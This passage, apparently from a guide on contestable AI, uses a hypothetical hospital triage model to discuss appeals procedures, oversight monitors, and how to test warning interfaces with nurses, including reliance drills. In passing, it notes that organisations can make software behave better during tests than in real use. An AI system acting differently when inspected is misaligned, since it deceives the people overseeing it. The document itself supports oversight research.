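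Lind may also want to challenge the choice to fill gaps with typical values, which affects every patient with a missing reading. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that people need to know why an organisation built and deployed a system as it did, as well as how the system reached a particular result. The file could link to a short account of who chose the typical values, why, and how the hospital tested them.

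The warning log can supply much of the file, but only if the software saves the details at the time. When the technician copied the 15 recovered readings into the patients' records, she could easily have overwritten the assumed values. Lind's record would then show 88 percent, and his rank would look inexplicable. The log should keep the original value, add the correction with its own timestamp, and identify the versions of the model and monitor. Any edit to an entry should leave a trace.

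A logged warning is a reason to doubt a patient's rank, but it doesn't prove the rank is wrong. A strong warning should be enough to trigger a review but not to settle it. A weak signal is much less likely to be correct, though it could support what the patient remembers. The monitor misses many of the patients whom the model ranks too low, so the hospital shouldn't reject a challenge just because the log is empty.

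If the log is missing, Stewart would require the organisation to justify its decision without it. Stewart would also require organisations to keep logs for three years, while the AI Act's minimum is six months. Without these requirements, a hospital could benefit from deleting evidence.

### The route to a reviewer

Amsterdam already has a simple version of such a process for parking fines. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how cars with cameras read number plates and software checks whether the driver has paid. If it finds no payment, a person examines four photographs for exceptions, such as a driver unloading, and sends a colleague to the street if in doubt. A driver who gets a fine has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs, so the driver and the reviewer can argue about the same evidence.

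*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) describes a framework with five features: built-in safeguards, interactive controls, explanations, requests for human intervention, and tools for outside scrutiny. The emergency department already has the first two if its software keeps patients without an oxygen reading near the top of the ranking and lets the nurse override a rank. An appeal adds the other three. Alfrink also wants systems to remain open to intervention throughout their life.

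Alfrink and colleagues also made a short film about an imagined camera car that detects rubbish. In it, a resident whose belongings the software mistakes for rubbish reads an explanation, contacts the city and works out a solution with an official. The city then has a person check images before anyone collects the items, so the complaint improves the system for other people too.

The researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants. Many wanted people to be able to reach a human and opposed a separate contact point for digital problems, because a resident may not know that software was involved. But the city's machine-learning systems could not use residents' feedback for retraining.

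Administrative law, which governs how people challenge official decisions, has dealt with similar problems for decades. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) draws on the Australian system, where good practice is to let people respond before an unfavourable decision is made. Afterwards, they can request a statement of the facts found, the evidence and the reasons. In a merits review, the reviewer considers whether the decision was right and can replace it, while a court conducting a judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful and can send the case back.

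For Lind, the procedure could work as follows.

| Step | What he does or receives | What the hospital must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the error | Calls the number in the letter or presses "Something was wrong with my visit" | One contact point, whether or not software was involved |
| State the ground | Chooses "Information was missing or wrong", "Something important was left out", "The rule was wrong", "I was treated unfairly" or "I don't know, please check" | Help in person or by telephone |
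| Attach evidence | Writes "Someone put a sensor on my finger when I arrived" | The file, attached automatically |
| Reach a reviewer | Gets the reviewer's name and a date for the reply | A senior clinician who wasn't on that shift and can correct the record, order care and suspend the model |
| Receive a reasoned reply | Learns what the reviewer found, why, and what happens next | A correction, and an outside body to go to if he disagrees |

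Letting patients answer "I don't know, please check" matters because they may suspect an error without being able to name it. The reviewer must also do more than run the model again, since the same data would produce the same rank.

The reply to Lind could give the same facts as the hospital's letter and then continue: "You were right. We have corrected your record and booked a check-up for you. We have also changed the program so that it no longer assumes a normal level for patients with breathing trouble. If you disagree with this reply, you can ask the health ombudsman to review it."

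If the reviewer had found that Lind was wrong, the reply should still have given the facts and reasons. A reply that said only "We reviewed your case and our decision stands" would have given him nothing specific to dispute.

None of this is fast enough for a patient who is still waiting. A later appeal can bring a check-up or compensation, but it can't shorten his wait. The whole procedure has to fit into a conversation with the nurse. He tells her that nobody seems to have his oxygen level, and she checks the record, measures it again, changes his place in the queue if necessary and tells him the result.

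### Perceived fairness and corrected errors

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people think a decision process is fairer if it includes explanations, human oversight or a right to appeal. Each of 267 participants read about a fictional process for deciding on a home or holiday loan, with some combination of these features. Explanations improved ratings of how fairly the process informed people, and a right to appeal improved ratings of how fair the procedure was. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight or the loan's purpose affected either rating.

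Some participants gave low ratings for how much say they would have and how much they could influence the result, even with a right to appeal. Human oversight may also have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. In an earlier experiment that Yurrita and colleagues cite, none of the appeal designs made decisions seem fairer.

Nobody in the loan experiment appealed, so the experiment couldn't show whether the appeal process would correct mistakes. An appeal office that rejected every complaint could have had the same description and the same ratings. Perceived fairness still matters, because people who expect unfair treatment may not appeal, but a hospital shouldn't use it as a measure of accuracy.

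In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people without expertise made parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation of its bias. As its title states, the explanations made decisions fairer. But a fairer set of decisions can still contain many individual mistakes, and the experiment did not include the people subject to the decisions.

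*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) comes closer to measuring corrections. Its participants had ten minutes per case to review requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. Only one group saw an AI assistant's recommendations and citations. The cases had reference answers, so the researchers could check whether each decision was right. An appeal experiment also needs reference answers, so that researchers can count how many wrong decisions reviewers correct and how many right ones they reverse.

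Good reviewers alone aren't enough. The share of all errors that appeals correct is:

errors corrected = share of wrongly treated people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

If 10 percent of the wrongly treated people appeal and 80 percent of those succeed, appeals correct only 8 percent of the errors.

### Gaming, secrecy, workload and unequal use

Organisations may fear that people will use evidence to manipulate the system. A patient who learns that breathlessness moves people up the queue could exaggerate it, though an oxygen measurement would often reveal the exaggeration. Showing him his own record after the visit carries much less risk, because he can't change a past reading. Letting people test the model is riskier, since repeated queries can help someone copy it or infer sensitive information.

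Stewart would limit each person to 50 queries, which may protect the model but is too few to test all 63 combinations of six features. Stewart points out that testers have used similar methods to detect housing discrimination since 1968. Organisations can cheat by making software behave better during tests than in real use, so Stewart also proposes unannounced inspections.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to showing people the facts about themselves than to releasing code. Lyons and colleagues describe how the school district in Houston used software to assess teachers and dismissed some of them. The software's maker refused to release its code or method. A group of teachers and their union successfully argued in court that they had too little information to challenge the decisions. Lind needs his measurements, the warning and the staff's response rather than the code. These belong in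 the hospital's records, and the hospital can require access to them when it buys the software. If a dispute does depend on the code, an independent expert could examine it in confidence.

The workload is harder to predict. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation, whose concerns included too many requests. Stewart cites 2 to 5 requests for personal data per 1,000 people a year in the EU, and a rate of about 4 percent a year for disputes over American credit reports. If similar shares of the hospital's 10,000 monthly patients challenged their rank, it would receive between 20 and 400 challenges a month. At half an hour each, they would take between 10 and 200 hours. The hospital could reduce the workload by letting patients correct simple errors while they wait, and by combining complaints about the same device.

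The most serious problem is probably that some people use appeals less than others. In Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, which Lyons and colleagues describe, 245 people chose not to appeal when a platform removed their content. Some didn't know how, and others expected no reply. Amsterdam's civil servants had seen wealthier neighbourhoods report more rubbish and get better service. If 30 percent of wrongly ranked patients in one group appeal and 5 percent in another, equally good reviewers will correct six times the share of errors in the first group.

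Interpreters, telephone help and case workers can narrow the gap, and a relative or patient organisation should be able to appeal on someone's behalf. But the hospital also needs to look for errors affecting people who don't complain. If Lind's appeal reveals the fault in device 7, the reviewer should have the safety team check all 105 missing readings. Otherwise, the hospital would correct only the record of the patient who knew how to appeal.

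## Testing the interface with users, from interviews to live use

The hospital now has designs for a warning, a set of controls, a patient letter and an appeals procedure, but nobody has used any of them. Many explanation methods are never tested with users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found that 128, or 0.7 percent, included an evaluation with people. *Position* (2026) surveyed machine-learning papers on explainability and found user studies in 11 percent and claims of faithfulness testing in 56 percent. Both counts probably miss some user studies, because the first relied on a keyword search and the second left out the conferences on human-computer interaction where such studies are more common.

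A faithful explanation can still lead a nurse to the wrong patient, and a hospital can discover this only by testing the explanation with nurses. It makes sense to start with cheap tests and move on to expensive ones.

| Stage | What the hospital learns | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and co-design | How people do the job and what they need | About a dozen nurses, patients and technicians |
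| Comprehension test | Whether people read each message as intended | Eight to ten people per message |
| Controlled experiment | Whether the explanation improves decisions | Dozens of people per version |
| Simulation | Whether people still cope on a long shift when failures are rare | About 20 nurses |
| Live use | Whether patients benefit | Everyone on shift |

### Interviews and co-design

People are poor at predicting how they will use an interface, so it helps to have them do the job before asking what they want. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops that did this, each with three people who had experience marking student tests. Each participant received 82 answers that an AI system had already marked and had 20 minutes to look for errors.

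That allows about 15 seconds per answer. Most participants still began re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they soon found hopeless and frustrating. One blamed the layout for looking like the exams they were used to marking.

This experience changed what the groups designed. Two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer and provided only a button to finish the whole task. One separated finding errors from correcting them, so that people wouldn't slip back into marking. All four added ways to sort or group the answers, for example to find students just below the pass mark.

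The designs were never built, so nobody knows whether they help people find errors. Participants wanted a more human-like AI to talk to, and one group drew a dancing penguin, but Faas and colleagues warn that such features may bias the people overseeing the system. Sorting would also help the second nurse in the emergency department, who could easily start triaging every patient on her review list again. But the task had no urgent cases, and postponing corrections wouldn't help her because her patients are still waiting.

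Interviews can reveal problems that a two-hour workshop can't, such as those that appear only after months of using alerts. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, interviewed 13 practitioners who build or need tools for monitoring machine-learning models. The practitioners wanted alerts that lead to an action. One described being woken at midnight by an alert about a change in the data that turned out not to exist: "I am going to be mad." Another pointed out that some real changes don't matter, such as an increase in an app's use at weekends. Similarly, a warning that an emergency department is seeing more breathless patients in winter would be correct but useless, because this happens every year.

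The practitioners also wanted the monitor to suggest actions rather than retrain the model by itself. Shergadwala and colleagues used the interviews to recommend adjustable thresholds, a record of each user's preferences and reports in ordinary language, but they did not test these. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells monitoring tools, and the interviewees already believed in monitoring, so the study was unlikely to include people who find it pointless.

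Interviewees can also be wrong about the technology. Some thought a monitoring tool must be able to run every model it monitors, but it can often work from the model's logs. Designers should treat interviews as evidence of what people experience and believe, and check technical claims separately.

Sometimes the eventual users have little time for interviews. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts when a turbine's brake pads will fail. Engineers use it to decide whether to send technicians up the tower, which is expensive and can be dangerous. The researchers worked mainly with the company's data analysts, whom they call "bridges" because the analysts understand both turbines and machine learning.

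At the analysts' request, the researchers added a page of similar past cases and a display showing whether each measurement raises or lowers the predicted risk. They also replaced their elaborate interface software with simpler software that they could change quickly. A nurse who works part-time with the IT department could be the hospital's liaison, but she can't replace the charge nurses in later tests because she knows the system too well to be confused by it.

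### Checking what people understand

In a walkthrough, people go through a mock-up step by step and comment on it. *How to Explain It to a Model Manager?* (Degen, Budnik and colleagues, 2023) reports a walkthrough with ten participants. The mock-up was for someone who looks after several AI systems in factories. In its example, a model's accuracy score drops from 61 to 37 percent after a factory changes its soldering paste. Separate screens show the symptom, the likely causes, the suggested actions and whether the chosen action worked.

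Designers can easily forget that last screen. In the current triage design, the warning just closes when the nurse enters an oxygen reading. A line such as "New rank 3, calculated 14:24" would show her that the reading reached the model.

Participants in the walkthrough chose which parts of the screen best helped them to understand, to trust the system and to act. Their answers help identify gaps, but people can think a message is clear and still misread it. The hospital should also hide the warning after a few seconds and ask factual questions: which patient it is about, what is missing, whether the monitor has established that he is seriously ill, and by when they must act. It should test status lines such as "Not checked" in the same way.

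A few people are enough to find common misreadings. If a share p of all nurses would misread a message, the chance that at least one of n participants does so is:

chance of finding the misreading = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the hospital tests a message with eight nurses, it has a 94 percent chance of finding a misreading that affects 30 percent of nurses, but only a 34 percent chance of finding one that affects 5 percent. Eight correct answers therefore don't prove that the message is safe.

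### Measuring decisions

To score decisions, the hospital needs correct answers, which a panel of doctors can agree on before the test without seeing the model's ranks. Each answer should depend on what a nurse could know at the time. If an oxygen reading is missing, measuring again is correct even if the level turns out to be normal. Whether to move the patient up the queue is a separate decision, which the hospital can score against the measured level.

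| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Correct action | Share of all cases, with and without a problem, in which the person did the right thing |
| Time to act | Time from the warning to the right action, and the share of people who acted before the deadline |
| Discrimination | How well people tell wrong ranks from right ones |
| Overreliance | Share of false warnings on which people acted |
| Underreliance | Share of correct warnings that people ignored or rejected |
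| Comprehension | Share of factual questions that people answered correctly |
| Workload | Rated effort, and how much other work suffered |
| Outcomes of appeals | Share of wrong decisions corrected, share of right ones reversed, and time until a correction |

The average time to act can mislead because it leaves out people who never act. If a confusing interface makes the slowest quarter of nurses give up, the average for the rest may look excellent. Measuring the share of all nurses who acted before the deadline keeps those who gave up in the calculation.

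The reliance measures in the table refer to the monitor. A nurse who ignores a correct warning relies too little on the monitor but too much on the ranking model, so a report has to state which system each reliance measure refers to.

Agreeing with a warning also doesn't prove that the nurse relied on it, because she may have already decided to move the man up. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 of them dealt with this by having people answer both before and after seeing the AI's advice. That would suit the second nurse, whose screen could prompt her for her own judgement first anyway. It would be unrealistic for the charge nurse, who doesn't write down a rank before reading a warning.

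### Separating discrimination from readiness to act

People can catch more problems either because they recognize them better or because they intervene more often. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to human oversight, separates the two. The measure of discrimination is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit occurs when the user moves up a patient whom the model ranked too low, and a false alarm occurs when the user moves up a patient whose rank was right. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is 0.

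A second measure, the criterion c, describes how much evidence people need before they intervene:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive value means that they hold back, and a negative value means that they intervene readily. Suppose the hospital compares two interfaces.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 75% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 25% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.674 | 1.036 |
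| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.282 | −0.674 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.96 | 1.71 |
| Criterion, c | 0.30 | −0.18 |

B catches more problems only because its users intervene more readily. They are worse than A's users at telling wrong ranks from right ones.

The hospital might still prefer B's results to A's. With 30 correct and 20 false warnings a month, B's users would catch three more patients than A's users and needlessly move three more, which seems an acceptable trade-off. But training A's users to intervene more readily would be a better option. If they also caught 85 percent, the formula predicts a false-alarm rate of about 18 percent, so they would catch the same three extra patients with fewer than two extra needless moves. This prediction assumes that the evidence for wrong and right ranks follows two bell curves of equal width.

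In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from a simulated AI system that was right 70 percent of the time, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and d′, a measure of how well people distinguish sets with the theme from sets without it, did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they reported a theme. Their criterion, which measures this threshold, was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone than with no AI, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. People who knew more about the task were better at distinguishing the sets, but their criterion was no different.

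Such a shift isn't always bad. These participants started out very reluctant to report a theme, so it may have helped some of them. But an accuracy score would have hidden the shift completely, and in a hospital the shift determines who has to wait.

Counting only hits is even worse because it rewards suspicion, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, although its reviewers were language models. They rejected nearly every recommendation with a planted error. But one model also rejected 96 percent of the correct recommendations when they came with a longer account of how someone had supposedly checked them, up from 58 percent with no account.

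The formula for d′ fails if someone catches everything or never raises a false alarm, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of problems, and likewise one half to the number of false alarms and one to the number of cases without a problem. A nurse who catches all five wrong ranks and needlessly moves one of 15 other patients then has rates of 5.5 ÷ 6 and 1.5 ÷ 16, and a d′ of 2.70. With so few cases this estimate is very rough, so the hospital should use it to compare groups, not individual nurses.

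### Why ratings can't stand in for decisions

It would be much easier to ask nurses which interface they trust. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether such ratings predict good decisions. Participants saw photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI system that was right 75 percent of the time gave its answer and explained it with either a list of the ingredients it had recognized or a set of four similar meals.

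In the main experiment, 65 people used both kinds of explanation. They trusted the AI more when the explanation was an ingredient list, and 63 percent preferred that kind. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48 percent of the time with the ingredient lists and 63 percent with the similar meals. A hospital that chose by preference would have picked the explanation with which people caught fewer of the AI's errors. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

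They also tested a common substitute for real decisions, in which people use the explanation to predict what the AI will answer. Another 183 people did this equally well with both explanations, and most preferred the one with similar meals. The substitute task therefore gave the opposite preference from the real decisions and didn't reveal the difference in catching errors. Predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, which people making a decision can skip. The hospital's comprehension test has the same problem, because it can show that nurses understand a warning when they read it but not that they will read it.

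Even asking people to think aloud may change the result. When 11 people thought aloud while making the real decisions, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations. The hospital can let nurses think aloud to find confusing wording, but not while measuring their decisions.

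Raees and Papangelis explain why trust and good decisions can diverge. Someone may trust a system because it agrees with them, or distrust it and still have to use it. Neither attitude shows whether they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Ratings are still worth collecting as a supplement to the decision measures, because nurses who hate an interface will find ways around it.

### Comparing versions of the warning

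A controlled experiment randomly assigns people to different versions of the interface and gives everyone the same cases. Comparing four versions would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of its explanation.

| Version | What the nurse sees | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | The patient's row only | How many problems nurses find unaided |
| Warning alone | "Rank may be too low." | Compared with no warning, what the signal adds |
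| Warning with reason | "Rank may be too low. Oxygen reading missing, normal level assumed." | Compared with the warning alone, what adding the reason changes |
| Warning with empty reason | "Rank may be too low because the monitor found a problem with it." | Compared with the real reason, whether the content matters |

A warning whose stated reason gives no information serves as the placebo. Each version of the warning that the hospital cares about needs a suitable comparison. The drone-monitoring experiment lacked one, so it couldn't separate the effect of shorter alerts from the effect of better choices about what to announce.

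The mix of correct and false warnings in a test matters as much as the versions being compared. If 60 percent of live warnings are correct, 60 percent of the test warnings should be too. If all the test warnings were correct, the most persuasive version would score best, even if it would also persuade users to accept false warnings.

Participants should also get no more feedback than they would at work. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to follow the always-right assistant more than the always-wrong one (67 percent of the time versus 21 percent). Without that feedback, they followed the always-right assistant 38 percent of the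 time and the always-wrong one 48 percent.

The charge nurse rarely finds out what she missed, so a test that revealed the right answer every time would teach her to use the monitor better than her real job will.

### How many people to test

Suppose nurses make the right decision in 60 percent of cases with the warning alone, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a rise to 75 percent with the reason added. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is about:

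n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 1.96 means the test has at most a 5 percent chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. The figure 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance (its power) of detecting the rise if it is real. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.75, n is about 149.

Ten decisions by one nurse aren't independent, because a cautious nurse is cautious every time. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between them is r, the hospital needs:

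decisions per group = n × [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With ten decisions per person and a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 149 × 2.8, or about 417 decisions, which requires 42 people. Longer sessions help little. With 50 decisions per person, each group would still need 33 people, and it would need at least 30 however many decisions each person made.

A test of overreliance needs more people because it can use only the false warnings. If four of every ten warnings are false, detecting the same rise in correctly rejected warnings takes 60 people per group.

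For complicated designs, researchers can choose a sample size by simulating many datasets that contain the expected effect and counting how often their analysis detects it. Jones and colleagues did this for their first experiment and arrived at 120 participants. They recruited 140 and kept 123 after removing people who failed attention checks, looked up answers or responded too fast.

Four groups of 42 would require 168 charge nurses, more than one hospital employs. Ordinary volunteers can't take their place because they can't judge a breathless patient. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used other people in place of the intended users, with about 309 participants on average, mostly without expertise in the task. Several hospitals could share the experiment, or one hospital could drop the version without a warning and let each nurse use two of the others in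 random order. Whoever runs the experiment should also decide beforehand which comparison matters most, because with enough comparisons one will probably look significant by chance.

### Testing the appeals procedure

The procedure for patients needs its own test, and asking people how fair it seems isn't enough. The hospital can give each volunteer the file of an invented visit, some with one planted error, such as another person's pulse reading, and some with none. It then records how many people notice the error, report it and get it corrected, and how long that takes. The volunteers should include people who need an interpreter and people who don't use the internet, with separate results for each group.

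Tests with reviewers need a similar mix of files. Suppose reviewers in a test correct 40 of 50 wrong decisions and reverse 5 of 50 right ones. If only one in ten real appeals concerns a wrong decision, the same rates would produce eight corrections and nine mistaken reversals per 100 appeals. In triage, a mistaken reversal usually leads to one unnecessary check-up. In a decision about a job or a loan, it could harm the applicant or someone else.

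### Long shifts and rare failures

A controlled experiment presents ten warnings in perhaps half an hour. At the high threshold, the live monitor gives fewer than two a day, so many eight-hour shifts would pass without one. The experiment's results may therefore be too optimistic.

Research on visual search suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as many targets when these appeared in 1 percent of cases instead of 50 percent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when at most 10 percent of cases contain one. Laboratory tasks often include a target in 50 percent of cases, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas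 breast screening finds cancer in about 0.3 to 0.4 percent of women. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners too, and describes it as stubborn.

When targets are rare, much of the change in people's performance is in how readily they report one. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely meet a target report fewer of the targets that appear, raise fewer false alarms, and answer "nothing there" faster. A nurse scanning a list of thirty patients may likewise see what she expects.

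People can also respond more slowly to warnings when hazards are less common. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people responded to a correctly timed warning in 0.28 seconds when every trial had a hazard and 1.67 seconds when half did. The two figures come from separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed. Detection also declines the longer people keep watch, according to earlier research summarized in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026).

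The simulation should therefore last several hours and include routine patients, ambulance crews, telephone calls and other alarms. One or two failures should come late and unannounced. For example, the monitor could give a correct warning during a resuscitation in one, and miss a wrong rank or go offline in another. The nurses should know that they are in a simulation but not what it is testing.

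Such a test can't measure small differences. If 20 nurses each face one failure and 12 deal with it, the success rate is 60 percent with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. But the test can expose serious flaws, such as a handset that nobody hears in the resuscitation room.

### Measuring live use

The hospital can start live use with the monitor running silently, then show warnings on a few shifts with an observer present, and only then show them everywhere. It also has to choose what to measure, and some outcomes may be too rare to show whether the interface helps. Zytek and colleagues planned to observe live use of their wind-turbine system for one to three months, but they note that only about one brake-pad failure occurs each month across all the turbines. Even if the interface did nothing, three months without a failure would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time.

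The researchers also considered total turbine downtime, which has too many other causes, and the share of alerts that engineers investigate further. They found the latter promising because it is practical to track and, in their view, reflects the quality of decisions. But a persuasive interface could raise that share by making engineers follow more false alerts, so counting the investigations that found a worn brake pad would be safer. They planned to compare the results with similar past periods but had no results when they wrote.

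In the emergency department, patients who deteriorate because of a wrong rank are also rare. A better measure is the time from arrival to a recorded oxygen reading for patients with breathing trouble, because there are many such patients and the warning should affect this time directly. The hospital could also show the warning every week but include the reason only in alternate weeks, so that no patient loses protection.

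### Planting failures to check attention

If real failures are rare, the hospital may not notice that people have stopped checking. Airports deal with the same problem by inserting recorded images of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this, and that employers use the results to identify screeners who miss too many of them. But some of the inserted images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective.

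*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI advice. A reliance drill deliberately makes an AI system's output worse to test whether the user notices. In the paper's example, an AI assistant drafts doctors' emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted medical error. If the doctor tries to send a draft with a planted error, the software stops it.

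A drill has five steps:

1. Decide what kind of error to plant. It should be serious enough to matter but not obvious.
2. Assess the risk, including whether someone can stop the drill in an emergency.
3. Run the drill.
4. Look for harm afterwards, including anxiety and excessive suspicion of the AI system.
5. Correct the problem, starting with feedback and moving to training or a redesign if many people fail.

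Some drills are too dangerous to run during live use. Hunter and colleagues give nuclear command and control as an example and would run such drills only in a training environment. The hospital should never give a real patient a false rank. It could instead add an invented patient to the second nurse's review list and reveal the test as soon as she decides, before she goes looking for him.

Half the invented patients should be ranked correctly, because otherwise a nurse who distrusts everything would pass every drill. Invented patients must also be rare. The review list has about 194 signals a month, of which 15 are correct. Adding one invented patient a day, half of them wrongly ranked, would double the number of real-looking problems and make the job easier than usual.

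Each person sees too few drills for their results to be a reliable measure of their skill. A doctor who sends 20 emails a day would see about five drills a year. A doctor who catches 80 percent of errors would still miss two or more of those five about one year in four. A hospital that disciplined people for missed drills would often punish good doctors, and others might learn to spot drills instead of errors.

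Accepting a planted error also doesn't always mean relying too much on AI. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. The hospital therefore needs to know how nurses do on the same cases without AI.

It isn't clear that drills improve attention. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students but haven't run it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. Drills are therefore better justified as a way to measure attention than as a way to improve it, as in the Anthropic study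 that replaced one approval prompt with a dangerous command.

### Before the launch

The hospital can use this checklist before it turns the warnings on for everyone.

- Charge nurses, the second nurse, technicians and patients have tried their own tasks.
- Doctors agreed on the right answers before the tests.
- People can explain every message and status line in their own words.
- The experiment had enough participants, a realistic share of false warnings and no unrealistic feedback.
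- Nurses have worked a long, busy simulated shift with an unannounced failure.
- Reviewers have handled appeals with and without planted errors.
- A named person reads the live results and has the authority to switch the warnings off.

Before the first test, the team should also write down which results would stop the launch, with exact limits, because a team that has spent a year on an interface can find a reason to accept almost any result.

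| Result | What to do before launching |
|---|---|
| Nurses discriminate worse with the reason than with the warning alone | Remove or rewrite the reason, however much they like it |
| An empty reason works as well as the real one in a test large enough to detect a difference | Launch without the reason, or find one that nurses can check |
| One nurse in ten acts after the deadline | Give the warning earlier or change how it reaches her |
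| Anyone takes "Monitor offline" or "Not checked" to mean that all is well | Redesign the status line and test it again |
| Nurses miss more of their other alarms | Reduce the number of warnings |
| Delays to other patients cause more harm than the warnings prevent | Change the recommended action or raise the threshold |
| Reviewers miss most planted errors or can't correct the record | Give them better files, more time or more authority |
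| One group of patients gets far fewer errors corrected than another | Add help for that group and check its records without waiting for appeals |
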